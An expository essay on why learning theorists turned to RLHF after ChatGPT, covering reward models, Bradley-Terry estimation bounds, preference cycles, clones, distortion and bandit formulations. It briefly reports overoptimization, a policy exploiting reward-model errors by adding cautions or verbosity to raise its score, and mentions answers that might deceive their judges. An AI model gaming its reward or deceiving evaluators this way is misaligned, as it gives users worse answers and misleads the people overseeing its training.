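# Why statistical learning theorists took up RLHF so quickly after 2022

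## RLHF, learning theory and the question of why they met

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and other companies use it for their chatbots. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how much a learner can infer from a given amount of data, and its practitioners mostly prove theorems. In January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, they began publishing theorems about RLHF as OpenAI practised it, and they have continued since. Why they took it up so quickly is open to dispute, and judging the possible answers requires some knowledge of both the method and the theory.

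### How RLHF works

PRISM is a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models. One participant asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, replied only "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, said this was correct as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use this pair as the running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians. The preference label is a single bit, so we can't tell from it whether the participant liked the correct name, the caution or the extra length.

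A company that wants more answers like the second one goes through three steps. The clearest public account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors.

The company begins with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the model learns to imitate them. Writing answers is slow, and many prompts have no single right answer. Picking the better of two answers is usually much easier than writing a good one, so the other two steps rely on these comparisons.

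Next comes the reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one number. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Engineers then choose $r$ to make the following loss small on average over the pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

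Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the other, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the gap between two scores determines the chance that one beats the other. If the Ramaphosa answer scores two points above the Zuma answer, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is about 88%. The labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

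The last step is policy optimization. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each response to a prompt, and here the policy is the language model itself. One policy might name Ramaphosa nine times in ten and Zuma once. In this step the policy answers a fresh prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts probability toward answers that score well. No person looks at these answers. The aim is to maximize the average of

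$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, meaning the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The second term is the KL penalty. Its average is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. An answer that the new policy gives four times as often as the reference policy did costs $\beta\log 4$ points.

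Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to prevent overoptimization, the point in training at which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Suppose the reward model has learned, from pairs like the South African one, to score cautious answers higher. The policy can then raise its reward by adding a caution to every answer. OpenAI (2022) acknowledged a similar problem when it launched ChatGPT, saying that the model was often excessively verbose. It blamed both overoptimization and trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

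RLHF still produced large gains. Labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in the model's original training.

### What learning theorists do

A learning theorist starts with assumptions about where the data come from, for instance that each comparison is an independent draw whose odds depend only on the gap in reward. The theorist then proves bounds on the error. An upper bound guarantees that, with a given amount of data, a particular method's error will very probably stay below a certain level. A lower bound gives a level of error that no method, known or unknown, can reliably beat. When the two bounds agree up to a constant factor, theorists regard the question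 as settled under those assumptions.

Lower bounds are less intuitive, so an example may help. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B either exactly 50% of the time or 51% of the time, and we want to tell which from 1,000 votes. The two cases produce almost the same data. One vote separates them by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most $0.01^2/0.25=0.0004$, and since the divergence adds up over independent votes, 1,000 votes separate them by at most 0.4. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of Fano's lemma that converts this into a limit on any decision rule. The rule's error rate must be at least $(1-\sqrt{0.4/2})/2$, or roughly 28%, in one of the two cases. Lowering that limit requires more votes.

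Most of the theorems in this field use a handful of terms besides "policy".

The reward is the number that the learner is designed to maximize. In RLHF, nobody observes the true reward, so a reward model estimates it. The model might score an answer at 1.5 when its true reward is only 0.5.

Sample complexity is the number of observations needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. By a standard inequality, about 18,500 votes are enough to estimate, to within one percentage point and with 95% probability, the share of people who prefer answer A.

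Regret is the total reward a learner gives up while learning by not acting optimally from the start. A chatbot that gives an answer one point worse than the best available in 300 of its first 1,000 conversations has a regret of 300. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that regret suits settings where occasional mistakes are tolerable. A clinical trial instead needs a guarantee that, with high probability, its final policy is close to the best one.

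The minimax rate is how fast the smallest worst-case error achievable by any method shrinks as data accumulate. For estimating the share of people who prefer answer A from $n$ votes, the rate is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many votes.

Results this exact are fairly new in reinforcement learning. Older analyses mostly described what happens as the data grow without limit. Chen and colleagues judge that the theory for finite amounts of data was underdeveloped until the last decade or two.

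### The dates

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (June 2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare video clips one or two seconds long, then used the comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API in January 2022 and published the paper in March. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with nearly the same methods, came out on November 30, 2022 (dated from co-founder Sam Altman's post in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*). *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, by the Berkeley researchers Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, was the first prominent theory paper and appeared in January 2023. Liu, Shi and Sun released their survey for statisticians in April 2026. By November 2026, RLHF had its own section in the monograph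 by Chen and colleagues, and new theorems were still coming out, including those in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

Theorists were studying learning from preferences before January 2023. Zhu and colleagues cite many earlier papers on ranking and on choosing between options by comparison, including several from 2019 to 2022 on reinforcement learning from preferences. In 2023, theorists turned to the pipeline that OpenAI had described, and they named OpenAI's products in their introductions.

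### Three explanations

Technical fit is the degree to which theorists can study a new problem using a theory they already have. RLHF fits learning theory well if its objects translate into that theory, its assumptions are ones the field already accepts, and the existing proofs carry over.

Translation is the easiest to check. Liu and colleagues give statisticians a short list of equivalents for RLHF terms. A prompt is a covariate (an input variable), a preference label is the outcome of a comparison, the reward model is a hidden score inferred from such outcomes, and the KL penalty is a form of regularization, the usual statistical method for keeping an estimate from straying too far. The translation fails where something that matters in practice has no statistical equivalent.

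The assumptions have to be familiar, but they don't have to be true. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a linear function of known, fixed features of the prompt and answer. In InstructGPT the features change during training, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, explaining that fixed features make the analysis simpler. Linear models of this kind are common in the theory that Steier surveys. The assumptions about labelers are shakier. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert goes through the axioms under which a single number can represent a person's preferences and concludes that essentially none of them hold in RLHF. Preferences change over time, depend on how the question is framed, and can even be circular.

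Zhu and colleagues draw very directly on an earlier proof, presenting their main bound on estimation error as a generalization of a 2015 theorem about ranking, with an analysis of similar structure. But existing theory doesn't cover everything. Chen and colleagues still consider it a significant challenge to account for uncertainty about the reward without estimating the reward explicitly, and Lambert complains that RLHF adopted reinforcement learning's optimizers without their guarantees, because those assumed a single, known reward.

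Another possible explanation is industry attention. A method used in popular commercial products gains prominence, and data and money tend to follow. The last is safety concern. Researchers may have chosen to work on RLHF because they wanted to prevent harm from AI systems.

These explanations are compatible. Christiano and colleagues cited worries about misalignment between human values and machine objectives as a reason for their 2017 work, and OpenAI described InstructGPT as the first application of its alignment research to its product. The product then made the method famous, and theorists who looked at it recognized a kind of problem they could prove results about. If any one of the safety concern, the industry attention or the fit with learning theory had been missing, the literature might be much smaller.

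The papers' own introductions, which authors write partly to persuade reviewers, don't settle much either. Zhu and colleagues open with the alignment problem, mention ChatGPT a few sentences later, and then use tools from ranking and offline reinforcement learning, so a reader could cite the same paper for each explanation. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) attributes the search for theory to the method's "tremendous empirical success". That sounds like a response to industry attention, but theorists also like to explain methods that work for no proven reason.

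### What each explanation predicts

It is more useful to ask what theorists would have done if one motive had been doing most of the work.

If RLHF's fit with learning theory were enough to explain the interest, the release of ChatGPT should have mattered little, because Christiano and colleagues had already written down the comparison model and its loss in 2017. Theorists could have started proving results then. But the fit improved in the meantime, since much of the work on learning from fixed datasets that Zhu and colleagues build on dates from 2021 and 2022. Fit could therefore explain a start in the early 2020s, but hardly a jump in one particular winter. If industry attention was the cause, the jump should have come just after November 2022. Safety concern should have brought in some theorists before that, most likely people who already worried about AI when few others did. It could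 also have produced a late jump if ChatGPT alarmed people who had given the matter little thought, and in that case the dates alone cannot distinguish it from industry attention.

The questions theorists chose are probably better evidence of their motives. Theorists drawn by the fit with their tools would study the parts of RLHF where those tools work, such as the sample complexity of estimating a linear reward, and avoid the parts where they work poorly, such as labelers who change their minds. Theorists drawn by industry would follow current practice, analyzing the estimator that OpenAI used, testing their ideas on public preference data, and switching to whatever method engineers adopted next. Theorists drawn by safety would study failures, such as policies that exploit errors in the reward model and averages that hide some groups' preferences, and would look for guarantees that harmful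 answers stay below a set frequency. They would also accept weaker theorems to work on a more dangerous problem.

Some attention has already moved from RLHF to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program such as a unit test or an answer checker supplies the reward and no one needs to compare answers. Liu and colleagues explain that this changes the statistical problem from estimating the reward to finding correct answers, which may be rare. If theorists took up RLHF because it fit their existing tools, they would keep working on comparisons as long as good theorems remained, and would enter RLVR where their tools for exploration applied. If industry attention drew them, they would move quickly, whether or not the old problems were finished. If they came for safety, they would have less reason to leave, because an answer checker can confirm that a sum is right but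 not that a reply is harmless.

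## Comparisons as a statistical estimation problem

Statisticians already knew the second step of RLHF, in which engineers fit a reward model to comparisons. Ernst Zermelo published the basic model in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of picking one item over another don't depend on what else is on offer. If that holds, each item has a positive weight, and people choose it with probability proportional to that weight. With two items and weights written as $e^{r}$, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

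The Plackett-Luce model, named partly after Plackett for a 1975 paper, extends this to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which a person picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. With three answers whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the first comes top with probability $e^2/(e^2+e+1)$, about 67%. The second then beats the third with probability 73%. The probability of that exact order is the product, about 49%.

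Learning theorists were studying pairwise comparisons well before chatbots were trained on them. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) had crowdsourcing in mind, such as workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk picking the better of two search results. They assumed $d$ items with hidden scores between $-B$ and $B$, and $n$ comparisons between pairs fixed in advance. They used the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE), which picks the scores that make the observed results most probable. They proved that its squared error in the score gaps, averaged over the pairs in the data, is of order $d/n$, and that no other estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They also found that asking people for numerical scores instead of comparisons changes only the constants.

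### The likelihood

Shah and colleagues gave every item its own score, unrelated to the others. This works for chess players but not for a chatbot, which can produce more answers than anyone could ever compare. A reward model has to carry over what it learns from one answer to similar ones, and the simplest way to do so is with a linear reward:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers that describes the prompt and answer, and $\theta$ contains a weight for each number. In practice, the numbers come from inside a language model. Liu and colleagues give $d$ as 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA and 12,288 for GPT-3.

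For comparison $i$, let $z_i=\phi(x_i,y_{w,i})-\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})$ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of the observed result is $\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)$. If the labels are independent, their probabilities multiply. Taking the negative logarithm gives the reward model's loss again, now as a function of the weights:

$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^n\log\left(1+e^{-\theta^\top z_i}\right)$$

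This is logistic regression, which most statistics students meet in their first course on regression, with feature differences as inputs and no intercept. Its matrix of second derivatives is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma(\theta^\top z_i)\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)\big)\,z_iz_i^\top$$

Each term is a positive number times $z_iz_i^\top$, so the loss never curves downward in any direction. It is convex, and an optimizer can't get stuck in a false minimum. (Engineers who retrain the whole network, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, lose this guarantee.)

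The data determine the rewards only up to a constant. Adding 10 points to every answer's reward doesn't change the differences between rewards, so it doesn't change the likelihood. The constant can vary by prompt, because labelers compare answers to the same prompt. If an answer to a question about South Africa scores 3 and a requested poem scores 2, the scores therefore don't show that the first answer is better. Theorists usually deal with this by requiring the weights to sum to zero.

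### How much a comparison reveals

Suppose answer A's reward is 1 point above answer B's. A should win $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%, of comparisons. If A in fact wins 73 out of 100, the estimated gap is $\log(0.73/0.27)\approx 0.99$. The standard error is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{100\times0.73\times0.27}}\approx0.23$$

so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 1.44.

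Now suppose the gap is 5. A wins 99.3% of the time, and $p(1-p)$ falls to about 0.0066. For an evenly matched pair it is 0.25, about 38 times as large, so estimating a gap of 5 takes about 38 times as many comparisons as estimating a gap near zero to the same precision. It takes about 30 times as many as a gap of 1, or nearly 3,000 comparisons instead of 100. This is because the size of a large gap can only be estimated from how often B wins, which is rare. In 100 comparisons there is about an even chance that B never wins, in which case the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated gap goes to infinity.

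Shah and colleagues showed that if the scores can be arbitrarily large, every estimator has infinite worst-case error. A theorist therefore has to assume some limit on the rewards.

### The bound of Zhu, Jiao and Jordan

Zhu and colleagues carried the 2015 analysis over to linear rewards. They assume that no feature vector is longer than $L$ and that the true weights $\theta^\star$ have length at most $B$, so rewards lie between $-LB$ and $LB$. Their Lemma 3.1 holds for any $\lambda>0$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

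$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the MLE and $C$ is a constant.

The familiar ratio $d/n$ grows with the number of features because each one adds a weight to learn. With 4,096 features and about 410,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.1. Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99% has little effect, since it adds only 2.3 to the 4,096.

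The left side measures error through the data covariance, $\Sigma_D=\frac1n\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$. Leaving $\lambda$ aside, the square of that norm equals $\frac1n\sum_i\big((\hat\theta-\theta^\star)^\top z_i\big)^2$, the average squared error in the reward gap over the pairs that labelers saw. So the lemma guarantees accuracy on pairs like those in the dataset. If the two answers in every pair had the same length, the weight on length could be badly wrong without affecting this error. A policy trained to maximize the estimated reward may then produce very long answers, and Zhu and colleagues prove that policies trained on the plain MLE can fail for this kind of reason. The small number $\lambda$ keeps the formula usable when the data don't cover some directions, but it adds a $\lambda B^2$ term to the bound.

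The factor $\gamma=1/(2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB})$ equals $p(1-p)$ for a reward gap of $LB$. Two rewards in that range can differ by as much as $2LB$, and Zhu and colleagues use $2LB$ in their later theorem on rankings split into pairs. At $LB=5$, $\gamma$ is 0.0066, as in the example above. Because the bound depends on $\gamma^2$, it requires about 1,400 times as much data as when $LB$ is near zero, whereas the direct calculation gave a factor of 38.

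The difference comes from the proof. The MLE's loss is no higher than the loss at the true weights, and the loss curves upward at a rate of at least $\gamma$. The estimate is therefore within roughly the slope at the true weights divided by $\gamma$ of the truth. That slope is an average of $n$ independent random terms with mean zero, so its size is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The proof combines the weakest possible curvature, which comes from lopsided comparisons, with the noise of evenly matched ones, even though no single pair has both.

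Much of this was already in print. The lemma generalizes the first ranking theorem of Shah and colleagues (2015), which covers the special case where each feature vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The argument that the rate is optimal also follows their paper. Zhu and colleagues cite similar confidence bounds for bandits by Faury and coauthors (2020) and for reinforcement learning by Pacchiano and coauthors (2021). To this step, Zhu and colleagues added arbitrary feature vectors and slightly better logarithmic factors. This close reliance on earlier results largely explains how a theory paper could appear so soon after ChatGPT.

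### Whole rankings or separate pairs

OpenAI's contractors ranked several answers at once, so a statistician would immediately ask how to estimate from rankings. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the natural estimator maximizes the probability of the whole ranking. OpenAI instead split each ranking into all its pairs and treated them as separate comparisons, even though the pairs overlap. If a labeler puts A above B and B above C, then A above C follows, yet splitting the ranking counts it as additional evidence. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers come from only eight successive choices of the best remaining answer.

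Zhu and colleagues proved that both estimators converge to the true weights. Splitting rankings into pairs doesn't prevent this because, in the Plackett-Luce model, any two answers taken from a ranking follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. For large samples, the full-ranking estimator has the smaller variance, by a general theorem about maximum likelihood from 1960. But their finite-sample bound is worse for the full-ranking estimator. For rankings of $K$ answers, it has an extra factor of $K^4$ under the square root, which they attribute to a loose analysis.

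Zhu and colleagues also ran a simulation, drawing three-dimensional features and weights at random and generating between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine answers. Both estimators' errors shrank as the data grew. The full-ranking estimator had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater with nine answers than with four. Because the features were random and the simulated labelers followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly, the experiment checks the theorem but provides little evidence about human rankings. People struggle to rank long lists, and the paper cites a recommendation to stop at seven items.

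This result is modest, but it shows what theorists could offer. They identified a step in OpenAI's procedure as a known type of estimator and suggested a better one that used the same data.

### Preferences that go in circles

All of these guarantees assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true. The model implies that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. A group can violate this even when each member is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No three rewards can reproduce this cycle, so the MLE gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every comparison. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses a cycle of this kind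 to argue for dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption.

Voting theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if there are no Condorcet cycles. They then modeled each labeler as drawing a ranking at random, with some rankings more likely than others. With three or more labelers, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

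The theorem is a less serious problem for RLHF than it seems. A cycle is almost inevitable among thousands of possible answers, but it may involve three bad answers that a trained model would never give. The theorem is also about exact representation, and a reward model that correctly predicts nearly all of the majority preferences could still be useful.

The problem led to new mathematics. Election theory usually deals with few candidates and many voters, while RLHF has few labelers per prompt and a huge number of answers. A Condorcet winner is an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. For the RLHF setting, the same team also found how fast the chance of such a winner falls to zero when rankings are not equally likely. With three labelers, it falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the number of answers $n$, up to logarithmic factors. These were the first tight bounds for such distributions,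 and the *Annals of Statistics*, a leading journal in the field, accepted the paper.

Other researchers replaced the reward model. In Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Google DeepMind introduced, a network estimates the probability that one answer beats another, and training searches for the equilibrium of a game between two policies. Theorists of dueling bandits already knew this solution. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a model that gives each answer several numbers instead of one and compares answers with a skew-symmetric formula, so swapping two answers flips the sign of the result. The model can represent cyclic preferences, and the computation needed to evaluate $K$ answers grows only in proportion to $K$.

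### Near-duplicate answers

In 1960, soon after Luce proposed his axiom, the economist Gérard Debreu objected that it fails when two options are nearly the same. In the usual illustration, commuters split evenly between a red bus and a blue one, and then a second company starts running identical red buses. By Luce's axiom, also known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the odds between any two buses must stay even, so each bus gets a third of the passengers. The red buses' share of the market therefore rises from half to two thirds, even though nobody's taste in colors has changed.

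Near-duplicates are common in text. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested how they affect a reward model, using questions such as whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give terse answers and GPT-4 fuller ones. When each query contained one answer from each model and most annotators preferred GPT-4's, the reward model correctly scored GPT-4's answers higher. When each query instead contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, and annotators picked a single favorite, the reward model scored GPT-3.5's higher, even though a large majority still preferred GPT-4's.

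Suppose 70% of people prefer fuller answers and choose at random among the three from GPT-4, while the other 30% choose the single answer from GPT-3.5. Each GPT-4 answer then wins about 23% of the time, and the GPT-3.5 answer wins 30%. A model that assumes independence treats this difference as one of quality and gives GPT-3.5 an advantage of $\log(30/23.3)$, or about 0.25 points.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw is not pronounced with ordinary pairs. Rankings wouldn't produce the reversal in this example either, since 70% of people would put the GPT-3.5 answer last. So the objection matters mainly to people who change the format of the questions.

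Duplicate answers can still distort the ranking learned from pairwise comparisons when people's tastes differ. If labelers compare every pair equally often, the MLE orders answers by their average win rate, much like the Borda count in elections. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 55%, and B beats C 80%. B ranks first, with an average of 60% to A's 57.5%. If a copy of A is added to the dataset, B faces its strongest opponent twice. B's average falls to 53% and A's only to 55%, so A now ranks first. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proved that the standard estimator has this weakness, which voting theorists have studied since 1987 under the name "independence of clones". The paper proposes giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the dataset, and proves that near-copies then barely change the learned rewards. A small case study,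 with language models standing in for annotators, agreed with the theory.

A more ambitious approach is to model the similarity itself. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) used the correlated probit model, in which a random person's rewards for all the answers follow a joint normal distribution. Someone who likes one terse answer will then probably like another. Pairwise comparisons can't reveal these correlations, because if all the average rewards are equal, every pair splits 50-50 whatever the correlations are. Asking people to pick the best of three answers solves this problem. Suppose the answers are "dog", "cat" and "feline" as guesses at a person's favorite pet (an example from Xu and colleagues), again with equal average rewards. "Dog" wins about half the time if the rewards for the other two move together, and a third of the time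 if all three are independent. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that best-of-three data determine the whole model, gave an efficient estimator with nearly optimal sample complexity, and reported better personalization on several real datasets.

Debreu's objection was more than 60 years old by then, and economists had long used models that avoid it. RLHF gave theorists a reason to work out what data are needed to learn this particular model, which nobody had shown before, according to Cherapanamjeri and colleagues.

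### People who disagree

Disagreement among annotators is a more serious problem, because collecting more data of the same kind can't fix it. If everyone's reward for A is 0.41 points above their reward for B, A wins 60% of comparisons. A also wins 60% if half the people favor A by 10 points and the other half favor B by about 1.4, but the average gap is then 4.3 points. If each person votes once and anonymously, the two datasets look the same. Strengthening the first group's preference for A can raise the average gap without limit while the win rate stays at 60%. Procaccia and colleagues proved more generally that with just two kinds of annotator and two answers, no algorithm can reliably recover the average reward, even from unlimited data.

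One response is to ask for richer feedback or to fit several types of people at once, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) covers both approaches. Another is to accept the loss and measure it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) did so in *Distortion of AI Alignment* using distortion, a concept that voting theorists had used since 2006. Distortion is the best average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 5 means that users may get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) traces the focus on averages to a 1955 theorem of Harsanyi's, which derives the sum of individual utilities from a few axioms about rational and impartial choice.

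Gölz and colleagues assume that each user has a private utility $u(x)$ between 0 and 1 for every answer $x$. Each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model, preferring $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where a larger $\beta$ means more decisive choices. When each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below $\beta/2$.

The population used in the proof is easy to reconstruct. When $\beta=10$, about 4.8% of users get utility 1 from a special answer and nothing from the rest, while everyone else gets 0.01 from each ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. The enthusiasts choose the special answer almost every time, and the majority reject it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every comparison splits 50-50 and the special answer can't be identified from the data. Yet its average utility is 0.048, about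 five times the 0.0095 of each other answer.

NLHF attains the $\beta/2$ limit. RLHF does somewhat worse when the policy may move freely, with a distortion between about $\beta$ and a multiple of $\beta^2$. But Gölz and colleagues found that its distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$ when the policy must stay near the reference policy, as it must in real systems.

Gölz and colleagues give an example with three answers. Nearly all the comparisons involve answer C, so the reward model fits those well and gets the order of A and B wrong. The reference policy almost never gives C, so the trained policy, which has to stay close to it, must choose between A and B, and it picks the wrong one. This failure requires comparisons drawn from a very different mix of answers than the reference policy produces. They left open what happens when the two mixes match.

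The answer came within about a year, at ICLR 2026, and Nika Haghtalab was an author of both papers. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, whose subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyzed a version of RLHF that caps the learned rewards. They found that the mismatch causes the exponential loss. In a representative case, the distortion is proportional to $\beta$ times the largest log ratio between the two distributions, up to logarithmic factors. When the distributions match, it is proportional to $\beta$ alone, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

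The reply is convincing on the narrow question. In practice, a company that collects comparisons between its own model's answers is close to the good case, while one that reuses comparisons of other companies' models may not be. But "decent" can still mean a loss that grows with $\beta$, and an average can be high while a minority does badly.

Theorists kept working on RLHF after the Bradley-Terry assumption failed. Cycles, clones and disagreement each had an existing literature in voting theory or economics, and each led to new theorems within about three years of ChatGPT. This is what technical fit would predict, since even the ways the model failed were familiar. However, the repaired models generally let people differ from one another but still treat each person's preferences as fixed. Lambert's complaints that preferences change over time and depend on how a question is framed still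 apply, as does the worry that an answer might deceive the person judging it. Some theorists may have looked at those problems and given up, but the literature would rarely show this because people seldom publish papers about problems they abandoned.

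## Prompts and answers as a bandit problem

A reward model is useful only if it leads to good answers, so the last step of RLHF turns estimated rewards into a policy. Learning theorists already had a standard problem of this kind, the contextual bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines learns what each one pays only by playing it. In the contextual version, the gambler also sees some information before each play, and the best machine depends on that information.

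Formally, each round begins with a context $x$ from a fixed distribution $\rho$. The learner chooses an action $y$ and receives a reward whose average is $r(x,y)$. The action has no effect on later contexts. The value of a policy $\pi$ is its average reward,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

and its suboptimality is the difference between the best achievable value and $J(\pi)$.

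In RLHF, the prompt is the context, the whole answer is the action, and the language model is the policy. Suppose half of a chatbot's users ask who the South African president is and the other half ask for a poem. The right name is worth 1 point, the wrong name −1, and any poem 0.5. A policy that gives the right name nine times in ten averages 0.8 on the first prompt and 0.65 overall. The best policy averages 0.75, so the first policy's suboptimality is 0.1.

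It was easy to see that prompts and answers could be treated as a bandit problem. Zhu and colleagues justify doing so in one sentence, on the grounds that OpenAI's contractors looked only at the current prompt when ranking answers. Ouyang and colleagues had already described their training setup as a bandit environment. Wei Xiong, then at the University of Illinois, fit the whole mapping on one slide of the lecture *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: From Theory to Algorithm*.

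Reinforcement learning usually deals with a harder problem, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action also changes the next state. An episode lasts $H$ steps, and $H$ is called the horizon. The learner has to discover how the environment responds and plan ahead. A contextual bandit is an MDP with $H=1$, so the learner doesn't have to do either.

### What a single step leaves out

A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A theorist could treat each token as an action, with the prompt and the text so far as the state, or treat the whole answer as one action. Treating the answer as one action doesn't exclude any policy, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. It also doesn't leave out any unknown state transitions, because the text so far and the next token fully determine the new text.

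Treating a whole answer as a single action makes the set of actions enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. A guarantee that gets worse with the number of actions is worthless at that scale, which is one reason theorists assume that rewards depend on a limited number of features. The one-step view also doesn't distinguish which part of an answer led to the preference. If an answer names the right president but gets the year of the election wrong, the label still applies to all of it. Working out which actions deserve credit is a long-standing problem in reinforcement learning called credit assignment.

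The bandit model leaves out more when the user replies. Engineers can include the earlier conversation in the prompt, so a bandit policy can take the past into account, but its reward covers only the current answer. Suppose someone asks "Who is the president?" without naming a country. A guess might be right 60% of the time. Asking "Which country?" gets no immediate reward but almost guarantees a correct answer on the next turn. A policy that maximizes one-step reward will guess, unless the labelers considered the next turn and preferred the question. The bandit model also assumes that prompts come from the same distribution whatever the chatbot says, but real users change what they ask based on its answers.

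Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to MDPs by adding up the features of all the steps in a trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions) and comparing the sums for two trajectories. The estimation error has a bound of the same form as before. The theory can therefore handle longer interactions, but someone has to collect comparisons of whole conversations, and the learner again has to deal with how users respond.

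### Learning from duels

An ordinary bandit learner receives a numerical reward after each action, but people who compare answers don't provide one. Theorists had been studying this problem for search engines since 2009.

Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, wanted to improve a search engine from its users' clicks. Clicks are a poor measure of absolute quality, because people tend to click on the top results whether or not they are relevant. But if an engine mixes the results of two ranking functions on one page, the clicks show which function the user prefers. In a dueling bandit, the learner therefore picks two actions at a time and sees only which one won. Yue and Joachims assumed that each ranking function $w$ has a hidden value $v(w)$, and that

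$$P(w \text{ beats } w')=\sigma\big(v(w)-v(w')\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a link function, a curve that converts a difference in value into a probability. One of their examples was the logistic curve, which gives the Bradley-Terry model.

Their regret measures how often users would have preferred the best function to the ones they were shown. If the best function would beat one of the pair 60% of the time and the other 70%, that round adds the excess over 50% for each, or $0.1+0.2=0.3$. The algorithm keeps a current function, tries another a small random step away, and moves in that direction if the new one wins. Yue and Joachims proved that its regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, so the bound on average regret per round falls like $T^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes 16 times as many searches.

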